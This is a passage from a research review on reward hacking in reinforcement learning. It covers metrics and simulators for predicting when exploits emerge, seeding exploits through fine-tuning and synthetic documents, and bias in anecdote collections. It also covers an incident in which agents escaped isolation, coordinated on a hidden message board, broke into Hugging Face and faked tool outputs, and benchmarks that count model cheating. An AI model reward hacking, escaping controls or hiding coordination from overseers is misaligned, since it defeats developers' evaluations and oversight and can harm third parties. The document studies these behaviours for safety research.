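| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

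The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. Its onset always fell within the predicted 90% window, but that window was wide, ranging from roughly half to almost twice the central estimate. Every onset came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

The team trained only policies for which the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest and the ranking was stable under resampling. The six successes therefore show that exposure works when the gap is clear, but not how well it separates two exploits with nearly equal exposure.

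### Why a different exploit can win later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the last. In the "{" run, both patterns eventually took hold, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{", although its exposure before training was only a third as high. The same happened in two other runs with two planted patterns. In all six runs where a second exploit took hold, the grader accepted it more often than the first.

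GRPO's advantages explain this. On average, training makes a sampled exploit more likely if the grader accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Early in training, the grader accepted about 21% of responses, so both "{" (69%) and "Thought process:" (86%) were well above average, and "{" was rewarded more often because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so "{" no longer had an advantage, but "Thought process:" still did.

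The policy must still be sampling the better exploit when this happens. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's outputs by then, and the policy kept using the first exploit.

### Easy problems produced no exploitation

All the takeovers in the main runs occurred on hard problems. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation on the hard problems and none showed it on the easy problems. Some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4 on easy problems but did not take over.

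The graders accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems early in training, but more than 60% of responses to easy ones. An exploit that works 61% of the time is far better than average in the first case and slightly worse than average in the second. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score, the expected advantage:

p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where p is the exploit's propensity, a is its acceptance rate, and q is the share of all responses that the grader accepts. With a = 0.61, the factor after p is 0.98 when q is 0.21, and −0.06 when q is 0.64. A negative value means that training should make the exploit rarer. This score had an AUC of 0.993 in the core runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems.

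The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small policy, on mathematics, with exploits they knew in advance and had mostly planted themselves. Their method ranks a given list of exploits and cannot identify any that are missing from it.

### The same starting policy, different onsets

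Deng and colleagues instead asked when, given one loophole, hacking will make up half of all rollouts. They carried out 325 training runs with 33 configurations on two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In 305 of the runs, the loophole let a program replace its own tests.

A higher starting rate of hacking did not guarantee an earlier onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more before RL took considerably longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Even when the team kept the starting policy fixed, the onset changed with the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate.

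Chance also had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that started with the problems least prone to hacking. This variation between repeated runs limits how precisely any measurement of the starting policy could predict the onset of a single run.

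To forecast onset, the team built a simulator called SimHack. It does not simulate the language model itself. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else:

1. Start with the probabilities measured by sampling the policy before RL.
2. Select the problems that the recipe would use at this step, and draw simulated rollouts for each.
3. Calculate each rollout's reward relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
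4. Adjust the probabilities on every problem, using learned estimates of how strongly a success on one problem affects the others.
5. Repeat until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again to get a range of possible onsets.

The team learned the estimates in the fourth step from ten runs of the 0.6B model and used them to predict onset for eight recipes on the 4B model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of predicting it from five real runs of the target recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

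One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, lowers the average error because both the simulator and the five-run comparison had an error of exactly zero on it. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset when runs don't reach 50%, and probably neither the real nor the simulated runs did so with this recipe. Without it, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for five real runs, so the simulator is still more accurate.

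A search over problem orders gives the clearest evidence that the training recipe matters. The team used SimHack to select four orders predicted to delay hacking, then tested them in real runs. The average onset of hacking was 96.6% later than with four standard orders, one of which deliberately put the most hack-prone problems first. All the runs used the same starting policy and the same set of problems, so the exploit's overall starting rate was also the same.

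### Why both results can be true

Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within the same run, so all of them were subject to the same learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts. The effects of these settings mostly cancel out when comparing which exploit comes first. Deng and colleagues compared onsets between runs, so the effects remain.

The timing formula from Lyu and colleagues is therefore specific to their training recipe, and a developer with a different recipe would need to fit a new line. Even in their own runs, which all used the same learning rate and batch size, the policies with only two planted patterns reached onset earlier than predicted.

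SimHack also depends on the starting probabilities, but adds a model of how training changes them. Unlike exposure, it needs earlier runs in the same environment in which the exploit had already appeared and a detector had labeled it. It can therefore help a developer predict when a known exploit will appear, but not discover a new one.

Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study, Li (2026), for the view that a policy that hacks more before RL will be overrun by hacking sooner. This is the Prime Intellect report on planted words, by Jessica Li, which also timed how long each rewarded word took to appear in half of the stories:

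| Rewarded word | Frequency before RL | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer without exception. This experiment resembles the one by Lyu and colleagues more than the one by Deng and colleagues, because every appearance of the word earned the bonus and the recipe stayed the same. The order of the last three words is less certain, since their frequencies probably come from three, two and one stories respectively.

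"Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" at the start, and its onset took 11 steps rather than 18. If onset time were inversely proportional to starting rate, it would have taken about four. The experiments used different models, rewards and learning rates, so the exact relationship probably varies between setups.

How well the exploit fits ordinary behavior may also matter. "Copper" and "Tuesday" were both rare, but "copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper key". Learning to use "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves, and nine other words the company tracked shifted in frequency by more than five percentage points.

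### Changing the prior with training examples

If prior probability matters, changing it before RL should change which exploits RL finds. Lyu and colleagues saw signs of this in their core runs. Exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. The trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), partly because only four of the 14 families ever took hold.

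Khalifa and colleagues provide a stronger test in *Countdown-Code*. Two of their eight models learned to cheat at the arithmetic puzzles through RL alone, and several others learned to cheat after SFT on o4-mini's solutions, about 1.2% of which were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat heavily, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B kept cheating rates below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B stayed honest.

To check whether SFT would have led to hacking even without the cheats, the researchers removed every cheat from the examples (fewer than 200 of 15,599) and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout RL, and it ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition. With the cheats included, the model had ended up cheating almost every time.

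They also varied the dose. They fine-tuned three 3B models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, then applied RL:

| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% cheats | With 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |

More cheats generally led to earlier hacking, but going from 10% to 20% made little difference to the final rate. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats is what matters. But every dataset had 2,000 examples, so the number of cheats rose with the proportion, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

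Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 60% through RL alone, without seeing any examples of cheating. Fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats may therefore have reduced its hacking, perhaps because the other 95% taught it to solve the puzzles. A dataset's effect on the prior depends on its honest examples as well as its dishonest ones.

### Does the training data determine the kind of exploit?

Khalifa and colleagues infer that the examples taught a specific method. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B overrode the checking function after SFT and RL, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained with RL alone, changed the target number. The inference is plausible, since o4-mini's own cheats included rewriting the checker to return "true". But the comparison involves two different models, and the larger one never learned to cheat without the examples, so we can't know which method it would have found on its own.

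The learned habit of cheating also extended to another method. On HumanEval's programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B cheated by writing the expected answers into its code instead of overriding a checker. The share of cheats among its solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B still cheated in only 3% of cases after SFT, but in 17% after RL on the puzzles.

### Knowledge without propensity

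A model can know how an exploit works and almost never use it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by continuing its pretraining on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it with RL in coding environments where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them and also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

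Outside researchers could not inspect Anthropic's model or training setup, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They generated about 70,000 documents, written as news articles, blog posts and research papers, about three ways to fool a test program. After training on them, they measured knowledge and propensity separately:

- **Knowledge:** when asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned one of the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that had not seen the documents.
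- **Propensity:** on coding problems without any hints, the models used the exploits at a very low but nonzero rate. The original models never used them.

RL then produced opposite results from similar-looking starting points. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure on four other models, all of which learned to hack even though the documents described the exploits as misaligned behavior.

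| Models that read the documents | Starting point | Exploits described during RL? | Learned to hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B and 32B | Pretrained | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Released by OpenAI after full training | No | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Released by OpenAI after full training | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Pretrained | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Pretrained | No | Yes, but later and less often |

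Every model that learned to hack without a description of the exploits in its prompt had read the documents straight after pretraining and then received only a short round of instruction tuning. The GPT-OSS models, which did not learn to hack without a description, had already been through OpenAI's full training, which may have made them less inclined to cheat. They are also reasoning models and may have solved more problems honestly, which would leave less advantage for an exploit. The experiments do not separate these explanations. The GPT-OSS models were able to carry out the exploits, since they learned to hack when the prompt described them.

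Hu and colleagues found that knowledge did not determine which exploit a model favored. The documents covered the same material for all four models, but Gemma and Llama mostly ended the program before the tests could fail, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly submitted a file that changed failures into passes.

### What a near-zero propensity leaves open

The models that later learned to hack and those that did not both had a measured propensity near zero. Propensity may still have mattered. Rates of one in 2,000 and one in two million both look like zero on a chart, but at 256 rollouts per step, the first produces an exploit about every eight steps and the second about every 7,800. The documents could have moved the Olmo models from the lower rate to the higher one without a visible change.

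Knowledge tests did not separate the models any better, because the documents had successfully implanted knowledge of the exploits. Before RL, a prompt describing the exploits made the GPT-OSS models hack more than their original versions, but generally not the Olmo models. A developer who used this increase to judge which models were at risk would have picked the two GPT-OSS models, which later failed to learn.

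Measuring a model's propensity to use an exploit is most useful when the sample is large enough to detect rates that matter for the planned run, and when the developer also knows how often the grader accepts the exploit and how often the policy succeeds honestly. Whether the model knows about the exploit also matters, because a model that does may start using it after only a small change in its training or prompt.

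### Testing knowledge during the run

Knowledge may be more predictive once RL has started. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that cheat and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the grader would accept it, and why. The knowledge score is the share of programs for which other models rated all three answers highly.

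The knowledge score passed 35% at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%. The score also helped predict later hacking among checkpoints with the same current hacking rate. Among those that hacked less than 5% of the time, the rate 20 steps later averaged 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

A high score may partly reflect longer training, since knowledge and hacking both increase over a run. The comparison controls for the current hacking rate, but not for the training step or how fast hacking is already rising. The category below 5% is also wide, and a checkpoint at 4% is much closer to a takeover than one at 0.01%.

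Beigi and colleagues also switched the model to an accurate grader after it had learned to hack. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its knowledge score barely changed. When they brought back the flawed grader after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. They interpret the rapid return as consistent with the model having kept its knowledge under the accurate grader.

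The remaining 3% may be enough to explain the second run's speed. Going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps raises the log-odds by about 0.11 per step, close to the growth rate that Wang and colleagues observed for a rewarded phrase in a first training run. A model that still cheats 3% of the time would produce about eight exploits in a batch of 256 attempts, so the second run could skip nearly all of the wait that delayed the first.

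## What can collections of anecdotes tell us?

The experiments described so far count both the exploits and the attempts in which an exploit could have occurred. The best-known examples of reward hacking come from collections of striking stories, which rarely include the number of attempts. A reader could easily conclude from these collections that exploits are usually ingenious and far from anything the system did before. How the stories were selected determines whether they support that conclusion.

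### How two collections came about

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, published *Specification gaming examples in AI* in 2018. Several people had already listed AI systems that met their stated objective in an unintended way, and Krakovna merged their lists into one meant to be "comprehensive and up-to-date". Readers can submit more cases through an online form. Krakovna checks whether they fit, clarifies or shortens the descriptions, and puts them in a common format. One saved copy of the list has about 70 entries.

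In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the problem as behavior that fulfills the letter of an objective but not its purpose. This is broader than reward hacking by a model in RL, and the list of examples also includes evolutionary algorithms. But the list only accepts "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so a program that hard-codes one answer out of ten and computes the other nine might not qualify. Krakovna also concluded from the list's reception that outreach tools have more impact when they are fun and easy to engage with. That is a reason to choose entertaining cases over typical ones.

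Another well-known collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, contains researchers' first-hand accounts of results that surprised them in their work with artificial evolution. This method makes random changes to a population of programs or simulated creatures and keeps those with the highest scores. In one account, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and an evolved program deleted that file. In another, creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk.

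Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers had mostly treated exploits as bugs to fix and shared the stories by word of mouth. The scientific literature therefore left out many exploits, and the collection added the ones that people remembered because they were surprising. Neither source records how many experiments produced no exploits.

### The boat that never finished its race

The most famous entry in Krakovna's list is probably the boat from CoastRunners, a racing game, which Clark and Amodei described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress toward the finish. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human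 players.

The post does not give enough information to calculate any of the four measures of distance. It does not report how often the agent circled before training, how far its policy moved, or at which step the circling began. A reader can roughly count the visible parts of the exploit (reach the lagoon, keep turning, time the turn to the targets' return), but cannot count the improbable decisions without the starting policy's probabilities.

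The exploit may have been quite close to the agent's behavior before training. The game rewarded each target separately, so training could strengthen one hit at a time, and the agent never had to produce the whole circle by chance. The story is memorable because of the contrast between a burning boat and a high score, which is unrelated to the exploit's starting probability.

Ten years later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows the same boat with a one-sentence caption and no data. Retelling the case has made it better known but has added no evidence about how common such exploits are.

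### How selection changes the picture

An exploit passes through four stages before it appears in a collection:

1. It occurs in some system.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone thinks it is worth telling others about.
4. A collector finds the account and includes it.

Every stage after the first can favor some exploits over others. Here is an invented example, in which 1% of 10,000 exploits are far from the model's prior behavior. People report half of these, but only 0.5% of the rest:

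| | Far from prior behavior | Close to prior behavior | Share that is far |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploits | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Reported exploits | 50 | About 50 | About 50% |

Every report in this example is accurate, yet the collection makes distant exploits look about 50 times as common as they are. The odds that a collected exploit is distant are the odds for all exploits multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rate for distant exploits to the rate for near ones. In this example, that is 1/99 × 100, or about 1.

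A collection of anecdotes can be strongly biased even if no single stage is. If detecting, telling and collecting each favor distant exploits by a factor of 4.6, together they favor them by a factor of nearly 100.

The calculation also works backward. Suppose half the entries in a collection look far from prior behavior. The true share then depends entirely on the reporting ratio:

| How much likelier people are to report a distant exploit | True share of distant exploits |
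|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

To estimate this ratio, a team would need every exploit from some set of runs, the distance for each, and a record of which ones anyone wrote about. The collections don't contain enough data for this because they include only the exploits that passed every stage.

People also select anecdotes for how surprising they are. An exploit can surprise people even if the model often produced it before reinforcement learning, so even the exploits that look far from the model's earlier behavior may not be.

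### Detectors can push the other way

Detectors usually look for known exploits. One built to catch overridden checkers would have missed the cheating by Khalifa and colleagues' 3B model. If unfamiliar exploits are also farther from the model's behavior before reinforcement learning, detectors will miss more of the distant ones, which works against the preference for surprising stories.

Suppose detectors in the example above find half of the close exploits but only 5% of the distant ones, and the hundredfold preference applies only to detected exploits. Reports then include about 2.5 distant exploits and 25 close ones, so distant exploits make up 9% of the collection instead of 50%, which is still nine times their true share. With a weaker preference for surprising stories, the collection could underrepresent distant exploits.

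The net direction of the bias is therefore uncertain. Weighting a collection's entries cannot fully correct the bias, because exploits that no detector recognizes are missing from the collection.

### The Hugging Face incident

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in leading companies' systems, where controlled study is impractical. In one such case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. Agents got around the controls that isolated them, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, attempts to cheat on the benchmark were a primary cause.

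The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of which used the main message board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. That is 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

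Even an exact percentage would not be an exploit rate in the earlier sense, because the agents did not act independently. Once one agent had posted a working method, any agent that read the board could follow it, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The message board also became part of the agents' input, and an agent that had read hundreds of messages about the attack was probably much more likely to take part than one working alone.

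Hugging Face's analysis of the incident found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. These figures describe the scale of the activity, not how many opportunities the agents had to start it.

The most informative ratio compares how often unsolved and previously solved tasks were discussed. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198)/(0.07/700)). Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible to solve honestly. The same agents might have produced a far smaller incident, or none, on a benchmark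 without such tasks.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all of which OpenAI had selected by searching for use of the message board or signs of the intrusion. More than 7% contained faked tool outputs, which agents had produced while experimenting with ways to alter their own records. That percentage applies to agents involved in the incident, not to all the agents OpenAI launched. It is also probably too low, because METR found the 96 such transcripts with an automated search that missed several others, including that of the agent that started the board.

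A model's share of the activity can be similarly misleading. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased internal model. This would suggest that Sol was less inclined to take part only if OpenAI had launched similar numbers of instances of each model on similar tasks.

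### How far was the incident from earlier behavior?

The published accounts give clues about how far exploits lie from earlier behavior, but they don't measure the distance. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found rising rates of two related behaviors, probing the surrounding infrastructure and communicating with other agents without permission. It says that training reinforced the probing, and it believes the communication began as a generalization from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the message board, however strange it looked, may have been fairly close to behavior that OpenAI had taught on purpose.

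To turn those rising rates into a distance, OpenAI would need the rate of a predefined event at the checkpoint where the run started. It improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, which should help it find similar cases but makes the definition of the event depend on the outcome. METR could not supply the starting rate, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training, and its investigators could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

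The dates also show how long an exploit can go unrecognized after it first appears. OpenAI traces the first message-board entry to a training run on May 12. One internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know its significance. A security alert on July 19, 68 days after the first entry, led to the discovery.

Strictly speaking, the attack was not a successful reward hack. Many agents had already worked out the hidden string by a shortcut but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. A collection that listed the incident as an exploit the grader rewarded would be wrong about the mechanism.

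### The case against anecdotes, and the reply

Criticism of anecdotal evidence predates language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the apes too readily and lacked a strong theory to test, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

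In a famous story from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people took this as a new name for the animal, but Washoe might have named the water and then the bird. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often Washoe combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace's team later recorded thousands of sign combinations by another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded from films that he was often imitating his teachers.

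Readers can make the same mistake with stories about reward hacking that quote a model's reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a newer survey of cases by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. That figure covers episodes that a detector had already identified as hacks. To judge whether such reasoning signals an exploit, we would also need to know how often it appears in episodes without hacks. The share may also change during training, since most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment lacked such reasoning.

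But one verified case can refute a claim that something never happens. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its own ability. After seven of its designs had failed, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. This run is enough to show that a model can state a rule and immediately break it, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

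A case is much more informative if someone also counts the attempts. Without that count, one exploit is compatible with any exploit rate above zero. One exploit in 10,000 attempts gives a 95% interval for the rate of about 0.00025% to 0.056%, which is wide but excludes a rate of 1%.

Cases can also suggest what to study. A chance observation about o4-mini led Khalifa and colleagues to test the effect of a few cheats in the training data.

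Whether a single case is enough depends on what it is used to justify. A company that learns its agents can escape their isolation has good reason to close the gap without first estimating how often they do, because one more escape could do serious damage. But the claim that RL usually finds exploits far from the model's prior behavior is about frequency, so selected cases can't support it, however many there are.

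### Studies that count the attempts

Benchmarks avoid part of the selection problem by fixing the tasks in advance and counting every attempt. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Among the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

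Phan and colleagues built CheatBench from difficult tasks in ten categories. Each task carries an expectation of honest work, and most contain a planted clue to a way to cheat. In one task, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata mentions a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue does not. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

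Four models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Gray Swan's benchmark | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate is at least five times higher on CheatBench than on the other benchmark, and the order of Grok and Gemini is reversed. Both results could be right, because a base rate depends on the tasks, prompts, tools and scoring rules, and these two benchmarks give models different opportunities to cheat.

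Scores differ just as much between categories within CheatBench. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of them, including software engineering and creative writing, but cheated in 62% of attempts at mathematical research. That category contributes 6.2 points to its overall score of 11.2. GPT-6 Sol scored 0% in software engineering and 100% in four other categories. The two models would have scored the same on a benchmark limited to software engineering, although their overall scores are 11% and 72%.

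An average can hide the same unevenness in Gray Swan's results. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean a small chance of cheating in each, or a 20% chance in one and none in the others. The relevant figure would be 20% for someone whose work resembles that scenario.

Small changes in the setup can matter more than the choice of model. Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions, with a general-purpose one. The average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 then rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. (These averages exclude one category, which tests whether models shift their estimates toward a user's views.) In a chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating. The original asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which could suggest that using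 a chess engine was acceptable.

A single cheating rate also combines how often an agent finds an opportunity to cheat with how often it takes one. An agent that cheats in 20% of attempts may find the planted clue every time and use it in a fifth of cases, or find it in a fifth of cases and always use it. On four matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models and used a smaller share of those they found, so their lower cheating rates partly reflect less thorough searching.

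The counting rule can also change a rate. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* itself also counts failed attempts to cheat and any search whose wording shows that the agent was looking for the specific exercise, so its rates would differ from the audit's even on identical transcripts.

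A low rate of cheating is reassuring only for opportunities like those in the test. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. The risk also grows with the number of opportunities. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

### Why a benchmark rate is not a distance

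These benchmarks, like Thaman's earlier one, measure finished models, so a model that cheats in 78% of attempts gets the same result however often its starting policy cheated. If the starting policy cheated in 50% of attempts on the same tasks, the change required at least 0.17 nats of KL divergence. If it cheated once in a million attempts, the change required at least 10.2 nats.

Comparing an older product with a newer one does not solve the problem, because GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are not checkpoints from before and after one RL run, and neither are DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. To measure distance with a benchmark, a developer would have to run it on the checkpoint that entered RL, with the same harness and prompts. If that checkpoint uses tools poorly, it might score low because it never finds the clues, and a separate count of clues found would reveal this.

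### What a case report should record

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat reported cases of cheating by leading models as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common cheating is. They recorded each benchmark result with its dataset version and test conditions where available, and each attack result with the target model, the judge and the number of attempts allowed. When these details were missing, they drew only a narrower, qualitative conclusion.

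Similar records would make reward-hacking cases more useful. To estimate distance as well as frequency, a report would need these details:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The rule for what counts as the exploit, and whether the team wrote it before or after seeing the case | Lets others count the same event |
| The checkpoint that entered the RL run, with its prompts, tools and sampling settings | Fixes the starting policy |
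| The number of attempts, exploits and accepted exploits, both before and after RL | Gives the starting probability, the exposure and the minimum KL |
| How often the starting policy earned the reward honestly | Shows what the exploit had to compete with |
| How the team chose which transcripts to read, and its detector's known misses and false alarms | Allows others to correct the counts |
| The decisions that led to the exploit, with a transcript | Makes it possible to measure each step's probability |
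| The training steps at which the exploit first appeared, first earned reward and passed a stated threshold, and when someone noticed it | Separates onset from discovery |
| Comparable runs in which the exploit did not appear | Supplies the missing part of the base rate |

Much of this fits in a few lines. For the overwrite-tests experiment, the core of the record would be how often the starting model hacked or tried to, how many of the training problems it solved, and when hacks began to outnumber correct solutions. A company that wants to keep the size of its runs secret could still publish the rates and the definition.

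A team that discovers an exploit late can still write a detector and apply it to saved rollouts. It can also measure the exploit's starting probability, but only if it kept the checkpoint from before the run.
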